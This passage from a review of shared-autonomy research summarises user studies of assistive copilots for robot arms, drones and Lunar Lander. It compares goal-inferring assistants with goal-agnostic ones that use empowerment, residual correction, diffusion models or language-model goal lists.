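Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, removed goal prediction from their experiment, so wrong guesses could not explain any dislike of the assistance. They told the robot which object the person was reaching for. The robot moved only while the person was moving the joystick, at a speed the person set, and only the direction combined the person's command with the robot's. They tested five levels of autonomy, from no assistance to a direction chosen entirely by the robot. Most studies of assistive robots test only one level, according to *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*.

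The 24 participants rated their sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing the arm to move. Their ratings fell as the robot's share of control rose, even though the robot was always heading for the right object. Across all trials, a stronger sense of agency went with a longer path (r = 0.52), partly because the robot's share affected both. In some trials with a large robot share, though, people took a nearly direct path and still rated their agency above neutral.

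Agency was also lower when the arm moved at a larger angle to the person's command. This fits a cognitive science theory that people compare the result they expect from an action with the result they see. The finding is also consistent with the grasping study, where one participant opposed the arm's movement even when the calculation used the true goal.

Collier and colleagues then gave people a dial to set the robot's share themselves. The average setting was at or close to one half in 53.6 per cent of trials, close to full assistance in 20.3 per cent and at zero in 4.7 per cent. The dial started at one half, and participants did not change it during the reach in two thirds of trials, so these figures may reflect the starting position more than what people want.

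Part of the discomfort may come from not knowing which goal the robot has inferred. Liu and colleagues had 20 people steer a dot towards one of two targets close together, and stopped each trial halfway. With ordinary assistance, people thought the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials, and they could name the target it had inferred in 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. When the robot exaggerated its path to reveal the inferred target, both figures rose to at least 96 per cent.

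With a real arm and 15 people, the exaggerated movement reduced joystick effort by 27 per cent, because people could see that the robot had inferred their goal and let go of the joystick sooner. The reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, but people rated the robot's behaviour as more intuitive, at 8.3 out of 10 against 5.1. They accepted slower help when they could tell what the robot was doing, the reverse of the result in the grasping study. In the study with the dot, some people found the strongest exaggeration too assertive. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal, and an exaggerated movement towards the wrong object could be harder to overrule.

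### Studies with disabled users

Most of these participants could have picked up the object with their own hands, so they had little to lose by turning down help. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to disabled people, whose sense of agency may differ. The practical stakes also differ for disabled people. According to *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, an expert user of a Kinova arm said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes.

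Even so, disabled users don't always want the most automation. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries operated a robotic arm either manually or in a fully automatic mode. The automatic mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. They also describe a feeding study in which people with mobility impairments tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control.

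Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, tested 12 people on two kitchen tasks, getting a drink and making popcorn. In the assisted mode, the person moved the arm roughly into place with a joystick until a camera on its wrist detected a printed tag on an object. A circle then appeared on a touchscreen, and when the person tapped it, the arm did the precise part of the task by itself.

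The assisted mode was faster overall, more successful and less tiring. Participants always did the assisted trials of each task before the manual ones, so practice should have favoured manual control, which makes these gains more convincing. But only six people preferred the assisted mode, while five preferred manual control and one had no preference.

This robot didn't infer the person's goal, because the person selected it by tapping a circle on a touchscreen. Javdani and colleagues had argued against asking people to state their goals, partly because earlier work suggested that doing so makes collaboration less effective. In the kitchen tasks, people reported a lower workload with the assisted mode than with the joystick alone, even though they had to tap. The method requires a tag on every object and a person who can use a touchscreen, which some people with severe paralysis cannot do.

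## User studies of help that does not use a goal set

Several copilots work without a list of options prepared in advance, such as circles to tap on a touchscreen or three known objects to steer towards. Researchers have tested most of them with the video game Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. The flags are in a different place each time, and the player can see them, but the copilot gets no information about where they are.

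The game suits goal-agnostic help because flying upright and slowing the descent are useful wherever the flags are. It is also very hard, so a copilot has plenty of room to help.

### Adding an empowerment bonus

Du and colleagues trained two copilots for the game. Both received the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 inputs. Both passed the player's input through unless they estimated that it was much worse than the best action, and both earned a reward for landing between the flags. They differed only in that one also earned an empowerment bonus, which Du and colleagues estimated with their variance proxy.

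Neither copilot was therefore strictly goal-agnostic. If a copilot earns its reward only at the right site, training favours using the player's inputs as clues to its location. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to implicit goal inference, though they consider it extremely difficult. The copilots did not, however, have a list of landing sites or compute probabilities for them.

They first tested the copilots with simulated pilots, each a flawed version of a program that had learned to play well. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each type.

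| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers left and right but never fires the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes. Without the bonus, this pilot did slightly worse with the copilot than alone. The bonus made no real difference for the slow pilot.

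### Twenty people and two copilots

Twenty people then played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each copilot. Half used the bonus copilot first, and nobody told the players how the two differed. Each copilot had already trained with the slow simulated pilot and kept learning as the person played.

People landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with the bonus and 17 per cent without it (p < 0.0001). Du and colleagues did not have the same people play without a copilot, so we can't tell how much either copilot improved on playing alone. They also did not test a copilot that explicitly inferred the landing site. The copilots were still learning, and one without the bonus might have caught up after more games.

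The survey results were weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, players agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55), that it improved their performance (6.4 against 5.6) and that they had enough control (4.7 against 3.6). All three differences looked significant before correction. But with seven questions there is a fair chance that one will look significant by luck, so Du and colleagues corrected the p-values for the number of questions. Only the first difference remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.007, while the other two had corrected p-values of 0.21 and 0.175.

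Players also tended to agree that both copilots often overrode useful inputs, with ratings averaging 4.5 for the bonus copilot and 5.35 for the other. When Du and colleagues asked whether they preferred the bonus copilot, the most common answer was 7, but the average was only 4.9. Comments suggest that the bonus made the craft steadier and slower but gave players less control over the side thrusters. Most players could cope with this. The copilot without the bonus sometimes swung the craft left while the player was steering right.

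### Why a copilot hovers

The steadiness depended on the weight of the bonus. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results in simulation with 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot hovered and never landed.

In that case, hovering earns the most reward. In the air, different thrusts take the craft to different places, so the variance of its end positions is high. Landing ends the game and the bonus with it. Suppose a landing earns 100 points, running out of time loses 100, and the game lasts at most 1,000 steps. If later points count as much as earlier ones, a bonus of 0.05 a step adds up to at most 50 points, so landing earns more. A bonus of 0.5 a step adds up to as much as 500 points, so the copilot earns more by keeping the player in the air.

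The landing reward prevents this as long as the bonus is small. It also means that the copilot relies on partial knowledge of the player's goal, since it is given that the player wants to land but not where.

### A reward for finishing the task

Du and colleagues took their basic method from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose copilot learns from a reward with two parts. A designer writes the first part, which in Lunar Lander penalises speed and tilt. The second part comes at the end of each attempt and depends on whether the person succeeded. The method therefore requires someone who can recognise success, but not a list of possible goals.

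The copilot estimates the value of each action, discards those that fall too far short of the best, and picks the remaining action most similar to the player's. Suppose the worst action is worth 0, the best 10 and the player's own 5. With a tolerance of 0.6, the copilot accepts any action worth at least 4, so it keeps the player's. With a tolerance of 0.2, it accepts only actions worth at least 8, so it replaces the player's action with the most similar one that qualifies.

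Twelve people tried the copilot in a version of Lunar Lander with sturdier landing legs. Each landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than alone. They also landed at the right site more often than the copilot did by itself, which is good evidence that the copilot was learning the location from their inputs. But they crashed more often than the copilot did by itself, and some found it too aggressive in stabilising the craft, which slowed the descent.

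Four people also flew a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects. The copilot had the pad's position but no information about which object the person wanted to film. People rarely reached the pad alone but consistently did so with help. They first turned the camera towards the object, then left most of the flying to the copilot. Four people are too few to measure the benefit, but the task shows how a person can supply the information about the goal that the copilot lacks.

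A larger study had a similar result. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people tried to land a drone on one of nine platforms in conditions that made depth hard to judge. The copilot's only information about which platform the pilot wanted came from the pilot's inputs and its own cameras. With the copilot, successful landings rose from 51.4 to 98.2 per cent.

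### Constraints that apply to any goal

A copilot can also leave the goal out of its reward altogether. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, add a correction to each of the player's inputs and train the copilot to keep the corrections as small as possible:

minimise E‖a_r‖, subject to J > d.

Here a_r is the correction, J is the expected total of a general reward and d is the lowest total the designer accepts. In Lunar Lander, the general reward penalises crashing, leaving the screen and using fuel, and favours slow, upright flight. It does not depend on the flags, so working out where the player is going would not increase the copilot's reward.

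Minimising the correction is meant to keep the player in charge. A copilot that only had to avoid crashes could do so by cancelling every input and keeping the craft still.

Sixteen people landed successfully about 90 per cent of the time on average with this copilot, significantly more than without it. The copilot also helped them in a second game, where they had to fly to a floating target. It had never trained on that task, so this is stronger evidence that its help works with unforeseen goals than a test with new landing sites would be. A copilot that inferred the goal from a list of landing sites would not have had the floating target on its list.

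The results were more mixed when another 16 people flew a simulated drone to a target in three dimensions. Crashes fell significantly for 11 of them, but success rose significantly for only 7. The copilot often overrode the pilots' commands in order to keep the drone steady, and the pilots ran out of time more often.

This problem could be much worse in simulation. Schaff and Walter trained one drone copilot with a simulated pilot that reacted late, and tested it with the same pilot. Crashes fell from 23 per cent to under 1 per cent, but success also fell, from 68 to 6 per cent, because the drone stayed in the air and rarely reached its destination. Hovering can therefore happen with any copilot whose objective rewards safe flight but leaves out the destination, not only with one that uses empowerment.

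The result also depends heavily on the simulated person used in training. Schaff and Walter trained their copilot for people with programs that imitated novices, including their mistakes. These methods don't need a user model that links actions to goals, but they still need a model of how people fly.

### Expert demonstrations

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) train a copilot without a reward or a simulated person. They record an expert program flying to many different goals, delete the goals from the recordings and train a diffusion model on what remains. The model learns to start with random noise and remove it in small steps until it has an action that an expert might take in a given situation, whatever the expert's goal.

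To help a player, the copilot adds noise to the player's input and then removes it with the model. The result lies somewhere between the player's input and an expert's action. A little noise hardly changes the input, but the maximum amount erases it. In a simulated test with the maximum noise, the copilot went to each of two goals about half the time, although the pilot always wanted the one on the left.

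The recorded demonstrations replace the goal set, so a designer does not need to list the goals. The copilot still cannot help with a goal unless the demonstrations include actions that lead to it.

Seventeen people landed successfully in 32 per cent of Lunar Lander games with this copilot and in 2 per cent without it. Most of the improvement may come from safer flying rather than from following the player's intentions. In a simulated test with the copilot, a pilot that gave no input still landed between the flags 27 per cent of the time.

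Yoneda and colleagues also had 14 people steer a real robot arm to place a ring on one of two posts while watching a video feed. With the method's help, the success rate rose from 89 to 100 per cent, and the average attempt took about a third fewer steps. This test shows that the method works on a real arm, but not that it is needed for this task, since a list of two goals would have been easy to write.

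### Stepping in only when every goal agrees

The diffusion copilot adjusts every input. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, keep the same kind of copilot but let it act only when its action is better than the player's for every possible goal. For N goals, they compute

A = (1/N) Σ sign[Q(a_c | g) − Q(a_p | g)],

summed over the goals g. Here a_c is the copilot's action, a_p is the player's, and Q is the reward that an expert heading for g could expect after that action. Each goal contributes +1 if the copilot's action is better and −1 if it is worse. The copilot takes over only when A = 1, which means that all the goals agree.

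The method uses a set of goals, although McMahan and colleagues call it goal-agnostic. It does not estimate which goal is more likely, so every goal counts equally however the person behaves. Hindsight optimization would let a large gain for one goal outweigh a small loss for another, but this method leaves the person in control if helping would be worse for even one goal.

In the earlier example, a gripper starts at (0, 0) with cups at (−3, 10) and (3, 10). If the person pushes sideways to the right, the copilot replaces the push, because a step forward would bring the gripper closer to both cups than the push would. If the person pushes straight at the right-hand cup, the copilot allows it, because a step forward would be better for the left-hand cup but slightly worse for the right-hand one. If someone steers one axis at a time, the copilot would replace their sideways pushes until the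 gripper was seven units up the centre line.

The copilot can still cause harm when the person's goal is missing from its list. If the person wants an unlisted napkin at (3, 0), moving forward is still better for reaching either cup, so the copilot carries the gripper away from the napkin. When nobody can list the goals, McMahan and colleagues use the positions the machine could reach next as stand-ins. In a simulation of an arm with targets that could appear anywhere, a pilot that made random errors hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 when the copilot had the true range of targets, and 2.9 when it used stand-ins.

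Eight people played Lunar Lander 90 times with each of three forms of control.

| Control | Landed between the flags | Landed elsewhere | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Copilot steps in when all goals agree | 91.7% | 0% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

The copilot that was always active prevented most crashes, but more than a quarter of the games ended with the craft in the wrong place or still in the air. When the copilot intervened only on clear mistakes, almost all of those failures disappeared, but there were a few more crashes. Players also found this limited copilot easier to use and felt more in control. The method needs an expert program that can estimate values for every goal, and such a program is easier to train for a game than for kitchen tasks.

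### Small corrections on a real robot arm

Much of the difficulty in steering a robot arm comes from contact with objects, which Lunar Lander involves only at the end. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, tested a copilot on tasks in which parts had to fit together with less than a millimetre to spare. Like Schaff and Walter's copilot, it adds a correction to each command. It learns in simulation from general penalties, such as one for pressing too hard, and from a reward for completing the task.

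Sha and colleagues simulated the person with a simple program that draws on less than five minutes of real steering recorded for each task. At each moment, the program looks up recorded commands similar to the current one and replays a short stretch of what followed, with small random disturbances. In simulated tests with this program as the person, a copilot trained with it averaged 81 per cent progress on tightening a nut, while a copilot trained with a neural network imitating the same recordings averaged 2 per cent.

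Twelve novices inserted pegs and meshed gears, and four experienced operators tightened a nut on a bolt. Success was higher with the copilot on all three tasks, by up to 30 per cent for the nut, and people reported less effort. When a person was picking up a peg, the copilot steadied the gripper above it and let the person decide when to close the gripper.

The copilot did not infer a goal, but it had little to infer because each task had one correct result, which the reward for success specified. The study supports leaving fine movements to the copilot when everyone knows the task. Sha and colleagues warn that their simulated person behaves the same way with or without help, while real people may change how they steer once they notice the corrections.

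### The missing comparison

All these copilots improved on some form of unassisted control or on a simpler copilot. None of the studies had people use both a copilot trained to increase empowerment and one that explicitly inferred their goals. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 also found no user study that made this comparison. Fu and colleagues, for example, tested their goal-inferring robot against teleoperation and two other assistance systems, neither of which used empowerment. McMahan and colleagues write that increasing empowerment typically gives worse performance than inferring the goal, but they did not test an empowerment copilot either.

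*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides indirect evidence from simulated pilots. When the copilot had the list of landing sites and a roughly correct user model, Bayesian goal inference helped the pilots more than learning directly from their inputs did.

In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues had 12 people steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. Their copilot estimates how likely each target is and uses all of these estimates, not just the most likely target, to set its share of control. They compared it with versions of two copilots that do not explicitly infer goals, and with a dial that let people set the copilot's share themselves.

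| Control | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| Person sets the copilot's share | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Learns from a task reward, as in the 2018 method | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| Steps in when all goals agree | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| Infers the goal | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

Goal inference was the most successful and the fastest, but it had favourable conditions. The targets were on its list, and Farhadi and colleagues had tuned its user model on 1,968 recorded cursor movements. The interface also highlighted the copilot's inferred target, and Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this alone can make help easier to use. The study did not test help for a person who wants a target missing from the list, the situation for which Du and colleagues proposed empowerment.

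## User studies with goals that nobody listed in advance

In Farhadi and colleagues' comparison, as in most studies of goal inference, the researchers wrote the list of targets. Since 2025, several groups have built robots that make the list themselves while the person works. If these lists reliably contained what people want, the main argument for helping without inferring the goal would be much weaker.

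### Listing what the camera can see

The simplest approach is to treat every visible object as a possible goal. VOSA (Vision-Only Shared Autonomy), the system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, uses a depth camera on the robot's wrist. Software removes the table from the image, an object detector counts the objects, and a clustering program divides the remaining points into that many groups. The centre of each group is a candidate goal. The robot scores each candidate by how close its hand is and how well the person's push points towards it, weighting closeness more than twice as heavily, and helps with the highest-scoring one.

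Eighteen people tried VOSA, direct teleoperation and a rival robot that scored possible goals in the same way as VOSA but got its list of goals from the experimenters. When that list was correct, VOSA was significantly faster than teleoperation and took at most about 10 per cent longer than the rival. In another task, the object to grasp stood behind and between two others, and the rival's list contained only those other two. The table gives people's average ratings of that task, from 1 to 7.

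| Rating | Direct teleoperation | Listed goals, true goal missing | VOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot recognised the objective | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Robot was quick | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Person felt in control | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Task was frustrating | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

People did significantly better without help than with the rival, which swung between the two listed objects while they tried to push past. One participant thought the task was impossible with it. People eventually succeeded only because the robot's share of control never exceeded 80 per cent. This is good evidence that a missing goal does the kind of harm the napkin calculation predicts, and that listing the goal removes most of it. Even so, 38 per cent of participants preferred to do this task without help, and 3 of the 18 preferred direct teleoperation in every task.

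A camera can locate objects, but it doesn't show what the person wants to do with them. VOSA can find objects to pick up, but the experimenters gave it the possible places to put them down.

### Asking a model what the person is doing

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text and answers in text. In its example, a person moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop is closer, but anyone who knows what pasta is for would expect the pot.

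CASPER first prompts the model to list plausible pairs of a skill and an object, such as pouring into the pot. It then gives the model a series of recent camera images, with an arrow marking the path of the robot's hand, and prompts it to pick the pair the person intends. It runs this second query several times in parallel and suggests an action aloud only if enough of the answers agree. The person accepts or refuses by pressing a key. If the person accepts, the robot carries out the whole step by itself and then hands back control.

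Thirteen people used a two-armed mobile robot for three tasks of two to five steps each, such as fetching a jar, carrying it to a table and pouring from it. Two of the methods compared with CASPER inferred the target from the hand's distance to each object, one of them with Bayes' rule. CASPER supplied both methods with the skill, so they only had to choose the object.

| Control | Success | Mean time |
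|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Picks target by distance | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Bayesian inference from distance | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

The two older methods did much worse than no help. In one test they selected a box of sweetener as the place to pour the pasta because the hand had moved closer to it. CASPER's advantage over teleoperation was significant but smaller than its advantage over these methods, and part of it comes from the robot's ability to do whole steps alone.

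CASPER has eight skills, and the tasks required no others. Some participants complained that the robot understood them but then failed partway, leaving the arm in a position that was harder to control. Others found it slow to respond.

### Candidate goals as particles

CASPER settles on one goal and then takes over. The system from Fu and colleagues instead tracks several possible goals and shares control with the person throughout. They describe the goal tracking as a particle filter, a standard method for estimating something hidden with a limited number of guesses, called particles. The filter gives each particle a weight, updates the weights as evidence arrives, and replaces old particles with new ones. Here each particle is a possible goal, the particles together are the goal set, and the weights are the belief about which goal the person has.

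Suppose the person has just picked up a sponge with the robot arm. The program turns the camera image into a written description and sends it to a language model many times in parallel, along with a record of the goals that the person has already completed or rejected. The first answer is "put the sponge in the microwave". Of the next 19, 12 are "clean the plate" and 7 are "wipe up the spill". The program reads the answers one by one and keeps estimating the probability that another answer would repeat a goal it has already seen:

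coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (answers so far).

The formula comes from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good on estimating species frequencies from a sample. After 20 answers, coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, which is the program's threshold, so it stops reading. It drops the microwave, which came up only once. The plate starts with a weight of 12/19 (63 per cent) and the spill with 7/19 (37 per cent).

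The next step is reweighting. For each goal g, the program works out the movement that the robot would make to achieve it. It then updates the weight with

w(g) ← w(g) · exp(β(cos θ_g + 1)),

and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here θ_g is the angle between the person's movement and the robot's movement for goal g, and β sets how fast the weights change. Take β = 1, and suppose the person pushes straight towards the spill, at right angles to the movement for the plate. Each update multiplies the odds in favour of the spill by e, about 2.7. The weight of the spill rises from 37 to 61 per cent after one update and to 81 per cent after two.

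That is above the 80 per cent at which the robot starts to help, so it now executes

0.1 a_R + 0.9 a_H,

where a_R is the robot's movement for the spill and a_H is the person's own. Only the person opens and closes the gripper. If the person had pushed away from both the plate and the spill, the robot would have stayed out of the way.

Meanwhile, the language model keeps proposing new goals, though less often than the weights change. Once the spill is gone, its next list might include "put the sponge in the sink".

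If the program asks for proposals only once, at the start, it can only reweight them afterward. It then has a fixed goal set and the Bayesian update that predict-then-blend and hindsight optimization both use. In the example, the robot would still be choosing between the plate and the spill as the person carried the sponge to the sink.

Fu and colleagues' robot helps only with the most likely goal, so their method is predict-then-blend with a changing list of goals. The framework would also allow averaging over the list, as hindsight optimization does. But the robot would then need a cost-to-go for every goal the language model generated, which is much easier to calculate for reaching a cup than for cleaning a plate.

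The stopping rule has two weaknesses. Coverage measures how much the language model repeats itself, not whether the list includes what the person wants. And as Fu and colleagues describe the rule, it would stop with a single goal on the list if the first two answers named the same goal, because no goal would have come up exactly once.

### Twelve people at a table

Fu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, who used a joystick to do household tasks on a table. Nobody told the robot which tasks people might do. Each person also used direct teleoperation, CASPER and *SAPS* (2026). SAPS blends the person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and an instruction into arm movements. SAPS had an advantage because participants told it their goal aloud.

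In the first two scenes, SAPS had trained on ten demonstrations of each task, while the particle filter and CASPER had ready-made code for the skills. People succeeded more often and finished faster with the particle filter than with SAPS or CASPER, and it identified the goal correctly more often than CASPER. Success and total time were about the same as with direct teleoperation, but people spent less of that time steering.

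People thought the particle-filter robot was better than all three alternatives at inferring their goals, helping them and improving over time. They found it about as intuitive as direct teleoperation. Eleven of the 12 preferred it, and the other preferred teleoperation. Participants said that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" and that SAPS "often resisted their inputs". Eight of the 12 ranked SAPS last, although it was the only assistant with no uncertainty about the goal. Fu and colleagues gave their robot a small share of control, which may explain much of its popularity, since people could overrule a wrong guess with little effort.

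CASPER did much worse here than in its own study, probably in part because both assistants that inferred goals ran on GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only language model, whereas CASPER was designed to use images. The tasks also had a 90-second limit, so each wrong suggestion used up a larger share of the time. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the annoyance wrong guesses cause than about which system guesses better.

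In the third scene, neither the training for SAPS nor the ready-made code covered the tasks. On the first attempt, people using the particle-filter robot had to steer throughout. The program recorded their movements, and the language model wrote code for the skill from the recording. By the third attempt, they all succeeded and steered less. SAPS succeeded about 67 per cent of the time. People repeated the tasks only with the particle-filter robot, so some of the improvement may come from their own practice.

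### Checking guesses against earlier actions

When this system makes a new list of goals, it weights each one by how often the language model proposed it. The person's earlier pushes affect these weights only through the record of completed and rejected goals. A model of how people guess each other's goals uses a more careful method.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, had people watch a builder stack lettered blocks and guess which word the builder was spelling. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. In one example, the builder puts I on top of N and K, which suggests "pink". Then the builder puts T on top of P. I, N and K still suggest "pink", but nobody spelling that word would cover the P.

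Their model proposes a few words by completing the letters stacked so far, much as a phone completes a word. It then gives each proposed word g the weight

P(g) · P(all actions so far | g) / Q(g).

P(g) is how likely the word is to be someone's goal, and Q(g) is how likely the model was to propose it. The middle term scores a new guess against everything the builder has done, including moves made before the model proposed that guess. Dividing by Q(g) keeps the model from favouring words just because it proposes them often. If it proposes one word four times as often as another, but both are equally likely to be the goal, each copy of the first word counts a quarter as much.

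The researchers compared the guesses of one hundred people with three models, scoring the overlap on a scale where 1 means identical. A model that kept track of two words scored 0.35, exact Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and a model that proposed words without checking them scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44. The differences between the models are small, and the researchers had tuned the settings on the same people's answers, so this is modest evidence that people reason like the two-word model.

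The study is more useful as evidence that a short list of candidate words can replace a long one. The model gave the true word an average probability of 15 per cent when it kept two words and 18 per cent when it kept ten, and keeping fifty did not raise it further. This was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words.

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) had already used the same methods in a household assistant. A neural network proposed goals, a planner checked them against the person's actions, and a particle filter kept track of the goals.

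*MindZero* trains a small language model to do all of this in a single pass. The model writes down several goals g_i with probabilities q_i, and its training reward is

Σ q_i log[P(actions | g_i) · P(g_i)] − Σ q_i log q_i.

The first sum is high when the goals explain what the person did and are plausible in themselves. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, which discourages the model from favoring one goal too soon. Training doesn't require data labeled with people's real goals.

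In a simulated household, the trained helper sped up a simulated person by 19.1 per cent. With only one goal at a time the gain was 10.3 per cent, and without the entropy term it was 5.2 per cent. When twelve real people took the simulated person's place, the helper sped them up by 19.7 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the same model without the training. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no special training, gave a gain of 23.4 per cent, which was not significantly different from the trained helper's.

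Commercial models were much less useful on a grid where the helper had to guess which two blocks a simulated person wanted to join. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no gain because their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. The trained helper cut the time by at least 23 per cent.

### Saying the goal, or having a model say it

A robot doesn't have to guess a person's goal if the person says what it is. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 17 novices used a robot arm to rearrange a table to match a photograph, for example by opening a drawer and putting a grape in it. The person spoke an instruction, and a vision-language-action model moved the arm. When the arm was about to grasp or release something, the system passed control to the person, whose joystick commands steered the movements the model generated.

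The vision-language-action model completed 13.7 per cent of the subtasks when it worked alone from spoken instructions. With the person's help it completed 91.3 per cent, while people using only the joystick completed 96.3 per cent. The assisted run took 325 seconds and the joystick run 306, but in the assisted run people used the joystick for only about 135 seconds and spoke for 48. They reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, but they trusted the system less.

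The robot doesn't always act on what the person says. In one run, the person asked for the grape, but the model kept the arm at the drawer and the person had to pull it away. Song and colleagues say that small corrections cannot reliably fix a serious misreading of an instruction. Many disabled people also cannot use spoken language as an interface, according to the VOSA study.

*I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Vision-Intention Model, which writes the instruction on the person's behalf. It uses a few camera images to describe the current action ("pick up the apple") and the mission it serves ("put the apple on the plate"). The person approves the mission, and a vision-language-action model finishes it. The researchers trained the model on 5,500 recorded episodes of robots at work.

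The model's descriptions were scored by how close they were in meaning to the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Descriptions of missions that had appeared in the training data scored 0.90. When neither the action nor the mission had appeared there, the mission score was 0.72, well above the best untrained model's 0.56. On a real robot arm, with five trials of each of five tasks, people steered for 35 per cent less time than when GPT-4o wrote the instructions.

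### What the new lists still miss

These systems deal well with ordinary goals that no designer wrote down. The VOSA study's grasping task had such a goal, as did most of the tasks that the researchers gave their participants. It is much less clear how the systems would deal with an unusual goal.

In Fu and colleagues' example, putting a sponge in the microwave counts as a valid but unlikely goal. Some people do this to kill germs in a damp sponge. A goal gets onto the list only if it comes up at least twice in 20 answers from the language model. If the model gives a person's goal in 2 per cent of its answers, the chance of that is only about 6 per cent. If it gives the goal in 10 per cent of its answers, the chance is 61 per cent. When a person steers away from every listed goal, the program has a reason to look further. But if the microwave is behind the plate, a person heading for the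 microwave also seems to be heading for the plate, so the program has no reason to look for another goal.

Other systems have the same bias towards what is usual. MindZero's reward is lower for goals that a language model rates as implausible. The Vision-Intention Model scores 0.78 for the mission before it receives any of the current action, and 0.85 when the action is nearly over, so most of its accuracy comes from the scene and what the person has already finished, rather than from what the person is doing now. People who do the expected thing get help early, but the system will tend to guess the expected goal even when someone is doing something else.

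The second difficulty is delay. The Vision-Intention Model takes 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to guess a goal, while the commercial models that Jia and colleagues tested over the internet took 1.9 to 3.5 seconds. Many movements last only a few seconds, so a slow guess may describe something the person has already done. Fu and colleagues reduce the problem by running the language model in the background while the weights change in real time, but a goal still has to be on the list before the person's pushes can count as evidence for it. A copilot that corrects clumsy movements without inferring their purpose can act on the first push.

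Confident wrong guesses are harder to prevent. CASPER measures confidence by the agreement between several answers, which reduced its false predictions. But the answers come from one model, so they can all contain the same mistake. Jia and colleagues say their model has no reliable measure of confidence. Asking for approval protects the person from a wrong action but interrupts them each time. Giving the robot a small share of control makes its mistakes less serious but limits how much it can do.

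The last gap is that a robot can guess the goal correctly and still be unable to help the person reach it. CASPER chooses from its eight skills, and Fu and colleagues' robot gives little help with a new task until someone has done it by hand. The five test tasks were not in the Vision-Intention Model's training data, but the researchers had trained the policy that carried them out on at least 100 demonstrations of each.

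Help that doesn't depend on knowing the goal could be useful when no candidate goal fits or the robot lacks the needed skill. In those cases, Fu and colleagues' robot returns full control to the person, who must steer the arm by joystick again. A copilot that steadied the gripper or prevented collisions could keep helping. Schaff and Walter's copilot did something similar in a game, where it helped people reach a kind of target it had never trained on. The evidence for robot arms is weaker, because the corrective copilot that Sha and colleagues tested had trained on each of its tasks.

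Empowerment might also help when a person's goal is not on the robot's list, but its benefits for a robot arm at a crowded table are unknown. None of these studies tested a goal-agnostic copilot as a fallback for goals missing from the list.
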